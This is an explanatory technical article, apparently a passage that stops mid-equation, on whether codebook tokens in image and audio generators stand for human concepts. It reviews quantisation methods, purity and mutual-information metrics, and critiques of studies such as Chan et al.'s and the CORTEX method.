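# Do the discrete tokens learned by image, video and audio generators correspond to human concepts?

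## What is a discrete token, and what would it take for one to stand for a concept?

Many programs that generate images, video or sound work on discrete tokens rather than directly on pixels or sound samples. A discrete token is a whole number that points to an entry in a finite list of vectors called the codebook. A tokenizer converts a picture into a sequence of tokens and back. A separate network, the prior, learns which sequences are likely and produces new ones. These sequences resemble written text, which is a sequence of words from a vocabulary, but it is not obvious that a codebook entry has a meaning a person could name, as a word does.

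Some early work suggested that a token might stand for a concept. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, argued for discrete representations partly on the grounds that language is discrete and can often describe an image concisely. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, described their codebook as one of "context-rich visual parts". But Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, ran a small study of two image tokenizers and found no evidence that a particular code represented a fixed visual concept in either. The question has practical consequences because, if codes do correspond to concepts, an auditor could count them to detect bias in a generator, and a user could edit a picture by changing a few numbers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Centric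 Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, pursue both uses.

The question applies only to discrete tokenizers. Others have no codebook and pass on continuous vectors. According to *Compression Tells Intelligence* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), continuous tokenizers dominate in systems that interpret images, while discrete ones are central to high-fidelity generation.

### From an image to a grid of numbers and back

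Take a photograph of a dog against the sky, 128 pixels wide and 128 high, and the original tokenizer of this kind, the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) of van den Oord and colleagues. Its encoder, a convolutional network, reduces the photograph to a 32 by 32 grid of vectors. Call the vector at one grid position z. The codebook holds 512 vectors of the same length, e₁ to e₅₁₂, and the quantiser replaces z with the nearest of them:

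k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖, and z_q = e_k.

If the vectors had only two components, an encoder output of (0.9, 0.2) might be replaced by the code (1, 0), and the difference of (−0.1, 0.2) would be lost. The tokenizer needs to keep only the index k for that position, which takes nine bits. The whole photograph shrinks from 393,216 bits to 9,216. To reconstruct the image, the decoder looks up the 1,024 vectors and computes pixels from the full grid. The reconstructions look slightly blurrier than the originals.

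Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codebook together, by minimising a loss with three terms:

L = −log p(x | z_q) + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg[e_k]‖².

Here x is the image, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the bracketed expression as a constant. The reconstruction term penalises differences between the decoded image and the original. The nearest-code lookup is a step function, so a small change in z usually leaves k the same, and no useful gradient passes back through the lookup. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which skips the quantiser on the backward pass by copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output.

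That gives the encoder a training signal but leaves the codebook without one. The middle term of the loss, the codebook loss, supplies it by pulling each code towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. The best position for a code is the average of those outputs, as in k-means clustering. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's outputs towards their codes so that they don't drift faster than the codes can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight β to 0.25 and found that results changed little for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

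A code is therefore the centre of a cluster of encoder outputs. A concept is a category or attribute that people can name and recognise, such as "dog" or "sky". A cluster need not match a concept, because the loss has no term for concepts and a cluster only has to help rebuild the picture.

The VQGAN of Esser and colleagues keeps this design but measures reconstruction quality differently. It replaces squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares images by features that affect how they look. It also adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real patches from reconstructed ones and so penalises blur. These changes allow stronger compression, typically to a 16 by 16 grid with 1,024 codes. The encoder also contains an attention layer that gathers context from the whole image, so a token in the corner of the grid may carry information about the middle.

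### The prior

A tokenizer alone can only give back pictures that someone has put in. New ones need a prior, which developers usually train after the tokenizer, with the tokenizer frozen. Esser and colleagues read the 16 by 16 grid as a sequence of 256 indices, s₁ to s₂₅₆, and train a transformer to predict each from those before it:

p(s) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

To generate an image, the program draws the first index from the predicted distribution and draws each later index given those before it, until the grid is full. The decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. Putting a class label such as "dog" in front of the sequence steers the image toward that class. MaskGIT, a widely used alternative to generating in reading order, starts with every position masked, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and repeats for the rest. Mentzer and colleagues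 generate an image in 12 such rounds.

The numbering of a VQ codebook is arbitrary. Swapping entries 12 and 480 in the codebook, and swapping the two numbers throughout the training data, leaves the prior with the same task. Any meaning a code has must come from where the encoder uses it, what the decoder produces from it, and which other codes it appears with.

### Other ways to arrange and build the codes

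The tokenizers described so far are grid tokenizers, in which each token belongs to the patch at the same position in the image, so the top-left token belongs to the top-left patch. A 1D tokenizer removes that link. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called TiTok. Its vision transformer takes in the image patches together with a small set of extra learned vectors, mixes information among all of them, then discards the patches and quantises only the extra vectors. The decoder receives these quantised vectors plus one blank placeholder for every patch location, and fills in the placeholders. TiTok can describe an image of 256 by 256 pixels with 32 tokens, where a grid tokenizer would commonly use 256 or 1,024. Because its tokens don't belong to particular patches, finding out whether they stand for concepts requires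 a different method from looking at the patch each token covers.

Residual vector quantisation (RVQ) describes each position with several codes instead of one. Audio codecs made it popular because it avoids the huge codebook that a single code would need. In an example from *SoundStream* (2021), audio at 6,000 bits per second and 75 frames per second has 80 bits per frame, and a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ vectors to use them all. RVQ uses the same 80 bits with eight codebooks of 1,024 vectors each. The first codebook quantises the encoder output, each later one quantises the error that remains, and the decoder receives the sum. In the two-component case above, the error was (−0.1, 0.2). If a second codebook offered (−0.1, 0.1), adding it would bring the total to (0.9, 0.1). EnCodec and the Descript Audio Codec work on the same principle, as *WaveRVQ* (2026) recounts, and *Autoregressive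 Image Generation using Residual Quantization* (2022) applied it to images. Because a later code is a correction that can follow many different first codes, there is little reason to expect it to stand for a thing by itself.

Mentzer and colleagues' finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) has no learned codebook. The encoder outputs only a handful of numbers per position, and FSQ squeezes each into a fixed range and rounds it to an integer, written as ẑ = round(f(z)). With d numbers and L allowed values for each, there are Lᵈ possible codes, so three numbers that can each be −1, 0 or 1 give 27 codes. FSQ doesn't need the codebook and commitment losses, and it uses nearly all of its codes. In tests on small ImageNet pictures, VQ used less than half of its codes once the codebook grew past 2,048. FSQ codes also have an internal structure that VQ codes lack, since codes such as (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1,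 0) share their first number. A concept could attach to that shared number instead of to any whole code. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, built a related quantiser, with learned values for each dimension, to encourage this.

### A code is not a token

A code is an entry in the codebook. A token is one use of a code at one position in one encoded image, clip or recording. If the quantiser picks code 3 at 400 places in the sky of the dog photograph, those are 400 tokens of one code. Published work often doesn't distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues, for example, use "token" both for codebook entries and for what appears at a position in the grid.

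"This code means sky" is a claim about every use of the code, so it can be false even when "this token shows sky" is true of one place in one picture. Van den Oord and colleagues noted in a footnote that an encoder and decoder could make the meaning of each discrete value depend on the values before it, much as the letter h sounds different after s and after t. Meaning can also depend on position. Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* that certain positions in TiTok's sequence carry attributes of the whole image, such as its lighting. A tally of codes against concepts combines all positions and contexts, so it will miss meanings that depend on either.

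### Four tests

People who say that a code corresponds to a concept may mean any of four things, and the claim can be true of a code in one sense but not in another.

One requirement is consistency, which means that the concept is present whenever the code appears. A code that covers dog fur in one picture and gravel in the next doesn't meet this requirement.

Concentration is the converse requirement, that the same code appears whenever the concept is present. If dogs are spread over forty codes, this requirement is not met, even if each code is perfectly consistent. Research on clustering calls consistency "homogeneity" and concentration "completeness". *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) combines the two in a single score.

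A token controls a concept if changing the token and decoding again changes the concept but leaves the rest of the picture or sound the same. Lao Beyer and colleagues ran this type of intervention on TiTok by trying all 4,096 codes at a chosen position and keeping the replacement that changed the image most. A code that consistently occurs with a concept may still not control it, because other tokens may carry the same information. The speech codec Mimi appears to be an example. Its first codebook is strongly associated with phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words. Yet *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (2026) reports that the recording sounded very similar to the original after that codebook's tokens were overwritten with arbitrary values. The researchers judged the similarity by ear and did not measure it, so the result is only suggestive.

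A code is nameable if people who look at twenty patches where it occurs can say what the patches share, and someone else can use that name to pick out another patch with the same code. Nameability is separate from consistency because counting how often a code occurs with each label can only find concepts that are on the researcher's list of labels. Suppose a code goes with the label "dog" 95% of the time, in a dataset where dogs are the only furry animals. People shown the patches might well call it "fur", and finding the same code in pictures of cats would support that name.

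How much each test matters depends on the purpose. Consistency is enough for detecting dogs by counting codes, but editing requires control. Poor concentration is perhaps the least serious failure, since languages have synonyms and remain readable. But it means that no single code can turn a concept on or off, and that counting any one code will miss some of the concept's uses.

### Purity and mutual information

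Speech researchers in particular use standard measures of consistency and concentration. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) defines them for phoneme labels and clusters of speech frames, but they work just as well for image patches and codes. Let p(y, z) be the share of patches that have concept label y and code z.

Code-to-concept purity, Σ_z max_y p(y, z), is the accuracy of guessing the concept from the code alone by always choosing that code's most common concept. Concept-to-code purity, Σ_y max_z p(y, z), is the accuracy of guessing the code from the concept alone by always choosing that concept's most common code.

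Purity looks only at the most common partner and ignores how the remainder is spread. Entropy takes in the whole distribution. H(y) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y) measures how uncertain the concept is before anyone looks at the code, and the conditional entropy H(y|z) = −Σ p(y, z) log p(y|z) measures how uncertain it is afterwards. The fraction of uncertainty that the code removes is the phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI:

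PNMI = 1 − H(y|z) / H(y).

Phone-normalized mutual information is 0 if the code gives no information about the concept and 1 if the code fully determines it. It is named after phones, the speech sounds for which Hsu, Bolte and colleagues defined it.

Now take 100 patches from pictures of dogs under open skies, and a tokenizer that uses four codes for them.

| | Dog patches | Sky patches |
|---|---|---|
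| Code 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Code 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Code 4 | 5 | 5 |

Guessing the concept from the code gets 30 + 20 + 40 + 5 of the 100 patches right, so purity is 0.95. The 55 dog patches and 45 sky patches give an H(y) of 0.993 bits. Codes 1, 2 and 3 leave no uncertainty about the concept. Code 4 leaves one bit but accounts for only a tenth of the patches, so H(y|z) is 0.1 bits and PNMI is 1 − 0.1/0.993, or about 0.90. When guessing the code from the concept, the best guess is code 1 for dog and code 3 for sky, which gets only 30 + 40 patches right, a concept-to-code purity of 0.70.

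The gap comes mostly from dog being split between codes 1 and 2. Merging those two codes raises concept-to-code purity to 0.90 and leaves the other two figures unchanged. PNMI can therefore be high even when a concept is scattered over any number of codes. None of the three figures measures control or nameability. For example, code 2 could represent the dogs' shadowed side, or it could be an accident of the encoder that nobody could describe.

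Larger codebooks tend to raise cluster-to-phone purity and lower phone-to-cluster purity. *HuBERT* reports a baseline that clusters simple acoustic features of speech. Going from 100 clusters to 500 raised cluster-to-phone purity from 0.335 to 0.356 and PNMI from 0.255 to 0.287, but lowered phone-to-cluster purity from 0.099 to 0.031. If every frame had its own cluster, the clusters would be useless even though cluster-to-phone purity would be 100%.

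### Why the scores need a chance baseline

The same problem can affect any large codebook tested on a small sample. Suppose half of all patches show dog and half show sky, and codes are assigned to them at random. A code that occurs once always has a purity of 1. A code that occurs twice gets two matching patches half the time, so its average purity is 0.75. The average falls to 0.69 for codes that occur five times, 0.62 for ten times and 0.54 for a hundred, which is close to the 0.50 expected of a meaningless code. Small counts inflate PNMI in the same way. If every code occurs exactly twice, random codes score about 0.5.

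The remedy is to measure the scores that chance would give on the same data. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to do this, which was devised for codebooks inside language models but works for any codebook. The procedure shuffles the assignment of items to codes, keeping the number of uses of each code the same, and then recomputes purity. The study also leaves out codes with fewer than five uses. In the dog-and-sky example, shuffling would give a purity of about 0.58 and a PNMI of about 0.02, so 0.95 and 0.90 are well above chance, as expected with only four codes for 100 patches. Vinh et al. (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, stress that the correction matters most when there are few data points relative to the number of clusters, which can easily happen with image codebooks. *LGQ*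 (2026) measured the mutual information between codes at two positions in an image, using 5,000 images and a codebook of 16,384 codes. That codebook allows about 268 million pairs of codes, and the estimate ran up against the maximum possible with 5,000 samples. The study therefore uses its figures to rank tokenizers, not to measure amounts of information.

Baselines also differ in what they rule out. Van den Oord and colleagues assigned each of 128 speech codes to its most likely phoneme and got 49.3% of the labels right, against 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme. The codes therefore beat a blind guess, but this comparison doesn't correct for the advantage that rare codes gain by chance. Comparing against shuffled codes would, although the advantage is probably small with only 128 codes.

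*Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026) reports a PNMI of 0.84 between Mimi's first-codebook codes and phonemes, 3.8 times the random level. Random codes would therefore score about 0.22 on the same recordings, and on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the result is still about 0.8. The recordings contain only two sentences, each read by more than fifty speakers, which gives each code few different contexts in which it could match more than one phoneme. On this sample, the codes show good consistency but poor concentration, since each phoneme is spread over several competing codes.

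## Do single image tokens stand for objects or their parts?

*Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad attempt to find out what single image tokens correspond to. The researchers treated an encoded image as a sentence and its tokens as words, and compared these sentences with text in 36 languages. They concluded that tokens mostly represent parts of objects, such as a head or a wheel, rather than whole objects or fine details. Their figures support this only weakly. For most of the tokenizers they tested, tokens matched parts hardly better than chance, and their labelling method would have hidden much of any real match.

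Chan and colleagues used five tokenizers, all grid tokenizers with vector quantisation. The first is the VQGAN of Esser and colleagues, which has 1,024 codes. The second comes from Chameleon, a model that reads and produces both text and images. This tokenizer has 8,192 codes, and its developers gave extra weight to faces during training. The third comes from the image generator LlamaGen and has 16,384 codes. The last two are the same tokenizer from the Stable Diffusion project, also with 16,384 codes, run on crops 256 pixels wide and again on crops 64 pixels wide.

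### Token frequencies

Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word in a long text is roughly proportional to 1/r, so a few words are very common and most are rare. Chan and colleagues report in a table caption that single image tokens do not follow this law, although their abstract states that visual languages "adhere to Zipfian distributions". They fitted a power law to the frequency counts, in a form where Zipf's law corresponds to an exponent of about 2, as *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) explains. The exponent averaged 4.37 for image tokens and 1.71 for words. Runs of three image tokens come closer to the law, with an exponent of 2.57, compared with 2.28 for runs of three words. *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) applies the same tests to audio.

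A second comparison measured how fast new words appear. Heaps' law holds that a text keeps introducing new words, at a falling rate, as it gets longer. Captions followed this law, but almost every image code appeared within the first 100 images. Chan and colleagues interpreted this as a high rate of "innovation" in images. But they counted by image, and an image can contain 1,024 tokens, while a caption has perhaps a dozen words. A hundred such images contain over 100,000 tokens, enough to use each of a thousand codes a hundred times. A codebook also has a fixed size, so new codes must eventually stop appearing.

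"Almost every code" must also mean almost every code that the tokenizer uses. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, the Stable Diffusion tokenizer used at most 1,024 of its 16,384 codes, since ten bits were enough to number all the different codes that occurred. VQGAN used at most 512 of its 1,024 codes.

The third comparison was how well words and image tokens compress. Huffman coding gives short bit strings to common symbols and long ones to rare symbols, so it saves space only if some symbols are much more common than others. It cut the average word from 13.8 bits to 9.0 (35%), but the average image token only from 11.0 bits to 10.7 (3%). Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that images reuse little structure.

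These statistics are very weak evidence about what tokens mean. The Zipf fit for single tokens and the Huffman saving depend only on how often each code occurs, so randomly shuffling all the tokens across all the images would leave both unchanged while removing any link between the codes and what the images show. Poor compression doesn't show a lack of meaning either. Huffman coding would save almost nothing on a list that names each of 1,000 bird species equally often, even though every name is meaningful.

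Designers also aim for even use of the codebook, since an unused code is wasted capacity. In *LGQ*'s tests with codebooks of 16,384 codes, its own tokenizer reached 99.7% of the maximum possible entropy, which leaves Huffman coding almost nothing to save. A rival, RotVQ, used just 164 codes for 43% of its tokens. Both encoded the same photographs, so the difference comes from how the tokenizers work rather than what the pictures show. The language-like laws are also easy to obtain. *Spontaneous emergence of linguistic statistical laws in images via artificial neural networks* (2025) found Zipf's and Heaps' laws in "words" defined from a neural network's image features, and both laws largely still held when the researchers degraded the images.

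The order of the tokens could reveal more than their frequency. Chan and colleagues trained a probabilistic grammar, which learns rules for building sequences out of nested phrases, on captions and on image tokens. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. It was about 25 for English and German captions and between 595 and 739 for images. But image tokens are also harder to predict from frequencies alone. The entropies in the compression test imply a perplexity of about 410 for the German captions and 855 for the tokens of the photographs they describe. The grammar reduced the captions' perplexity to 25 but the image tokens' only to 672. It may have helped less with images partly because it received the grid row by row, which separates a patch from the one directly below it.

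They also built a vector for each code and each caption word from its co-occurrences, then looked for a rotation that would align the two sets of vectors. The fit was poor for every pairing of tokenizer and language, with distances above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

### Matching codes to labelled parts

A direct test needs pictures with marked parts. *SPIN* (Myers-Dean, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,387 photographs of single objects, with outlines around each object, its parts and their sub-parts. It labels 40 kinds of part, such as a quadruped's head, and 203 kinds of sub-part, such as an eye or a mouth. Chan and colleagues counted how often each code occurred with each label, and computed the two purities and PNMI.

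The table gives their results for code-to-concept purity and PNMI, in per cent. The uses per code are estimated by dividing the number of tokens in SPIN's photographs by the number of codes in use.

| Tokenizer | Uses per code | Purity: wholes | Purity: parts | Purity: sub-parts | PNMI: wholes | PNMI: parts | PNMI: sub-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 256 pixels | over 10,000 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
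| VQGAN | about 5,500 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chameleon | about 3,500 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, 64 pixels | about 350 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| LlamaGen | about 160 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 4.5 | 13.3 |

Purity is highest for parts in every row of the table, which is the basis for the claim that tokens represent parts. Concept-to-code purity stayed below 1% for every tokenizer and label type. Chan and colleagues infer from this that tokenizers spread the same part over many codes.

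The way Chan and colleagues assigned labels undermines both readings. They used whole-image labels, whereas Hsu and colleagues had a phoneme label for every frame of speech. A token therefore counts towards "bird head" if a bird head appears anywhere in the picture, even if the token itself covers sky. SPIN's photographs have 2.9 part labels each on average, so a code that occurred only on bird heads would also count towards bodies and wings, and would have a purity of around a third. For sub-parts, with about ten labels per photograph, it would be around a tenth.

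Concept-to-code purity has an even lower ceiling. If every bird head covered exactly one patch and always received the same code, that code would still be only one token in a picture of 256, for a score of 0.4%. A score under 1% is therefore almost unavoidable for small parts, whether or not the tokenizer scatters them across different codes. The outlines that Myers-Dean and colleagues drew would have allowed a separate label for each patch, which would have avoided both problems.

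Three of the five tokenizers have a purity between 4.2% and 4.4%, which is only slightly better than always guessing the most common part without looking at the code. That guess would be right about 4% of the time, because SPIN has 29,818 part labels and at most 1,200 photographs of any one type of object.

Codes may also have higher purity for parts than for wholes simply because there are fewer part labels to choose from. Chan and colleagues presumably labelled wholes with the finer ImageNet categories, of which SPIN's parent dataset has 158. They can't have used SPIN's 11 broad object types, because a code's most common label would then account for at least an eleventh of its uses, and the purities for wholes are all below 5%. With the ImageNet categories, there would be 40 labels for parts, 158 for wholes and 203 for sub-parts, and purity falls in that order for every tokenizer.

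In Chan and colleagues' table, PNMI is highest for wholes in four of the five tokenizers, although they write that it is generally higher for sub-parts than for parts or wholes. Sub-parts lead only with the 64-pixel crops, by a tenth of a point, and parts come last in all five. Taken at face value, this would mean that codes are least informative about parts, the opposite of what the purity scores suggest.

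Chance can account for much of the contradiction. Even if K codes are unrelated to M labels, a sample of N tokens will show mutual information of about (K − 1)(M − 1)/2N nats (units based on natural logarithms). Adding labels therefore raises PNMI, even though it lowers purity. LlamaGen uses about 16,000 codes, and SPIN provides about 2.7 million tokens. With 158 labels, the formula gives 0.47 nats, or about 9% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with the reported 13.7%. With the 40 part labels, it gives about 3%, compared with the reported 4.5%. Both chance estimates are probably too low, because the formula treats tokens as independent, but all the tokens in a photograph share its labels.

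The same effect explains why LlamaGen appears to do best. It has the fewest uses per code, and both purity and PNMI rise in the table as uses per code fall. Chan and colleagues do not report a baseline from shuffled codes.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of the PNMI. Even the tokenizer with over 10,000 uses per code has a PNMI of 0.9% for wholes, and by the formula, chance would account for less than 0.2%. But the labels describe whole images, so the rest could come from backgrounds. For example, a code for water would help predict "fish" even if it never covered a fish. All of these figures are far below the 84% that Saloev and colleagues measured for phonemes in Mimi's first codebook, but they paired each token with its own phoneme, so the gap is partly due to better labels.

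### Evidence from other image codebooks

Nobody seems to have rerun the SPIN test on a generator's tokenizer with a label for each patch. The closest experiment, in *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, used an image encoder that doesn't generate anything. Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026) designed this encoder to gather an image into a small number of summary vectors, each of which tends to draw on one region. They then trained a codebook of 4,096 entries on these vectors. To label an entry, they used the part outlines in PartImageNet, the dataset that SPIN extends, to check which part each summary vector drew on most.

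On average, an entry's most common part accounted for only 32% of its uses, against 15% for a random baseline. That is about twice as good as chance, in an encoder whose design favours parts. A codebook of 65,535 entries raised the figure to 36% but left 90% of the entries unused. Some entries do look like concepts, such as one that the researchers labelled "car tyre", which also picked out bicycle wheels. The researchers caution that the encoder groups whatever tends to appear together, which may not be a part that a person would name.

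The later evidence on generators' codebooks is mostly pictures and examples. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) plots VQGAN's codes on a two-dimensional map with patches from photographs of golden retrievers, pirate ships, valleys and sea anemones. Several categories share each code, which the researchers call semantic ambiguity. This is evidence against codes that stand for whole objects, but it can't rule out codes for materials, textures or parts, because a code that meant "blue sky" should occur with both ships and valleys.

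Codes also vary with image quality. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) applied ten levels of distortion to 1,000 images and found that the distribution of tokens shifted, with degraded images producing more random patterns, even though the objects in the images stayed the same. A tokenizer can reproduce blur and noise only by recording them in its codes, so a code that stands for "dog's ear" in a sharp photograph may be replaced by another in a blurred one.

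*Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) gives the most encouraging examples. Its tokenizer produces tokens that have no order and no fixed place in the image. Images with six tokens of code 65 consistently show birds, and images with twelve tokens of code 162 show dogs. These are selected examples without an error rate, and they concern how many times a code occurs, so a single token of code 65 might be weak evidence of a bird. Yang and colleagues' 2025 method for finding bias in image generators likewise links a concept to a group of tokens.

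## Can a set of image tokens be tied to a named concept?

Even if no single code stands for "goldfinch", a group of codes might. Yang and colleagues built a method called CORTEX (Concept-Oriented Token Explanation) to find such groups. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it lists the codes that tend to cover the parts of a picture a classifier uses to recognise the class. This does not show that the codes stand for the class, because Yang and colleagues did not check what the codes cover in pictures of other things or whether the generator depends on them.

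### From a classifier to a list of codes

An image generator turns a class name into tokens, and CORTEX trains a classifier to predict the class from the tokens. Yang and colleagues used a VQGAN with 16,384 codes to generate a million training pictures, 1,000 for each class, and kept each picture's 16 by 16 grid of tokens. The classifier takes as input E, which is this grid with every token replaced by its codebook vector of 256 numbers, and outputs a probability f_y(E) for each class y.

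The best of three classifiers, a convolutional network, identified the right class for 53% of new pictures. A version with residual connections (ResNet) reached 51% and a transformer 49%. Four standard image classifiers did only slightly better working from the decoded pictures, at 56% to 59%, probably because many of the generated pictures don't clearly show their class. But good accuracy is little evidence about what individual codes represent. The decoder can rebuild the picture from the grid, so the class must be recoverable from the grid as a whole, however that information is spread across the codes.

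The next step is to find which tokens the classifier depends on. CORTEX computes the gradient of f_y, which measures how much the probability of class y would change if each number in E changed slightly. Gradients can be erratic, so it averages them over N copies of E with random noise ε added:

S = (1/N) Σₗ ∇f_y(E + εₗ).

The importance of the token at position j is the largest absolute value among its 256 gradients:

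importance(j, y) = maxₖ |S(k, j)|.

CORTEX takes the 20 most important tokens in each training picture of a class, pools them, and keeps the 100 codes that occur most often as its explanation of the class.

The absolute value discards the sign of the gradient, so a token can score highly because it counts against the class. The score also measures the effect of tiny changes to a vector, whereas a real token can only change by switching to another code. And CORTEX doesn't compare lists across classes, so a code that is common everywhere could appear on many of them.

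Yang and colleagues' example images are more encouraging. In several generated images of black grouse, the same code covers the bird's red crown, and in several generated images of candles, another code covers the flame. These are selected examples, each from a single class. Yang and colleagues don't report testing whether people can name what such patches share. Nobody else seems to have published such a test or a replication of CORTEX.

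### Masking the patches

To check the lists, Yang and colleagues took new pictures of each class, masked every patch whose code was on the class's list, and ran the four standard classifiers on the masked pictures. If the patches matter, accuracy should fall. As a baseline, they masked the 100 codes that occur most often in pictures of the class, regardless of importance score.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell using CORTEX lists from two of the three token classifiers. It leaves out the convolutional classifier, which gave almost the same results as the ResNet.

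| Image classifier | Accuracy before masking | Fall: CORTEX with ResNet | Fall: CORTEX with transformer | Fall: frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 45.5 | 42.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 46.8 | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.6 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 36.0 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Average patches masked, of 256 | | 41 | 46 | 64 |

CORTEX with the ResNet did more damage than the baseline in every comparison while masking about a third fewer patches. With the transformer, it did more damage than the baseline on two classifiers and less on the other two, although it also masked fewer patches. The method therefore depends on a good token classifier, and its advantage over counting codes is modest.

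The large falls for the two ResNets are hard to interpret because holes anywhere in a picture disrupt such networks' predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet50 quickly changed its predictions even when the least relevant patches went first. With half of each picture hidden at random, its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the picture was hidden, its predictions had little to do with the original content. The frequency baseline in CORTEX hides a quarter of each picture, so much of its 41.9-point fall may come from the holes, and the same could be true of CORTEX's 46.8-point fall. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that hiding irrelevant parts of medical scans pushed a model towards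 "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible.

Masking random patches would show how much of the damage comes from the holes themselves. Yang and colleagues tested their importance scores against random masking within individual pictures, and the two vision transformers lost confidence faster when the highest-scoring patches were masked. They report no such control for the lists of 100 codes. But CORTEX did more damage than the baseline with a smaller mask, which holes alone can't easily explain, so its patches probably do matter more.

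ViT-B/16 gives the clearest result because it is least affected by missing patches. After masking, its accuracy was 49.4%, or 84% of its original level. The listed codes therefore cover useful evidence for a class, but most pictures remain recognisable without them. The accuracy of the other transformer, ViT-B/32, fell by 36 points on the same pictures. It processes an image in squares 32 pixels wide, so a masked patch of 16 by 16 pixels may disrupt a square with four times its area.

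The masking test shows that a list carries over to new pictures of the same class, but not that its codes keep their meaning in pictures of other classes. Suppose the list for "goldfinch" contains a code for bright yellow texture. Masking that code would hide the goldfinch's feathers and make the bird harder to recognise, even if the same code covers the peel in every picture of a lemon. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues would have to count how often each list's codes appear in pictures of the other 999 classes.

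### Counting codes to measure bias

Yang and colleagues also used CORTEX to look for bias in DALL-E mini, an open text-to-image generator. They generated 10,000 pictures from the prompt "A black doctor in the hospital" and 10,000 from "A white doctor in the hospital", then trained a classifier to predict from a picture's tokens which prompt had produced it. The classifier was right 99.95% of the time. They then used CORTEX to list ten codes for each group. In 2,000 pictures from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital", "white doctor" codes appeared 8.55 times per picture and "black doctor" codes 2.32 times, a ratio of 3.7 to 1.

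The ratio depends on how many tokens CORTEX takes from each training picture to build its lists. It was calculated from lists that used the 20 most important tokens, and it falls to 3.0 with the top ten and 2.0 with the top five. In a parallel test, the ratio of "male" to "female" codes ranged from 1.6 to 2.4.

The importance score has a further problem when there are only two concepts. The two probabilities add up to one, so

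∇f_white = −∇f_black.

Taking absolute values removes the minus sign, so every token in a picture gets the same importance for "white doctor" as for "black doctor". The two lists differ only because they come from different pictures, one set of white doctors and one of black doctors. A code can therefore get onto the "white doctor" list because it is common in places that matter to the classifier, such as faces, even if it isn't evidence of a white doctor.

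Interpreting the counts also requires knowing how often each list's codes appear in pictures whose group is known. A count of 8.55 would be strong evidence if "white doctor" codes appeared nine times in a typical picture of a white doctor and once in a picture of a black doctor, but weak evidence if they appeared seven times in the latter. Yang and colleagues had 1,000 test pictures of each group but don't report these counts. They write that the neutral prompt consistently produced white male doctors. If so, most of the 2.32 "black doctor" tokens per picture must be false alarms, and the ratio of 3.7 understates the bias.

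They also report an effect size, Cliff's δ, of 0.456 for the difference between the two counts. They state that δ runs from −1 to 1, as it usually does, but the formula they print can't exceed 0.5. If 0.456 is on the usual scale, the "white" count is higher than the "black" count in about 73% of comparisons between pictures, counting ties as half. If it comes from the printed formula, the share is about 96%.

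DALL-E mini is clearly biased. In *Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images*, Cheong, Abedin and colleagues (2024) examined the model's pictures and found that it tends to show dozens of occupations as all male or all female. Pilots, builders and plumbers, for example, were men. Token counts also indicate this bias, but an auditor would learn more from looking at the pictures or running the 99.95%-accurate classifier on them.

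### Searching the codebook

The lists can include only tokens that appear in generated images. CORTEX's second method instead searches the whole codebook for tokens that would make the classifier predict a chosen class.

A search that follows gradients can't move smoothly from one code to another, so it works on probabilities instead. A matrix P holds, for each of the 256 positions, a probability for each of the 16,384 codes. At each step, the Gumbel-Softmax method adds random noise gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability pᵢ at a position and computes

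yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

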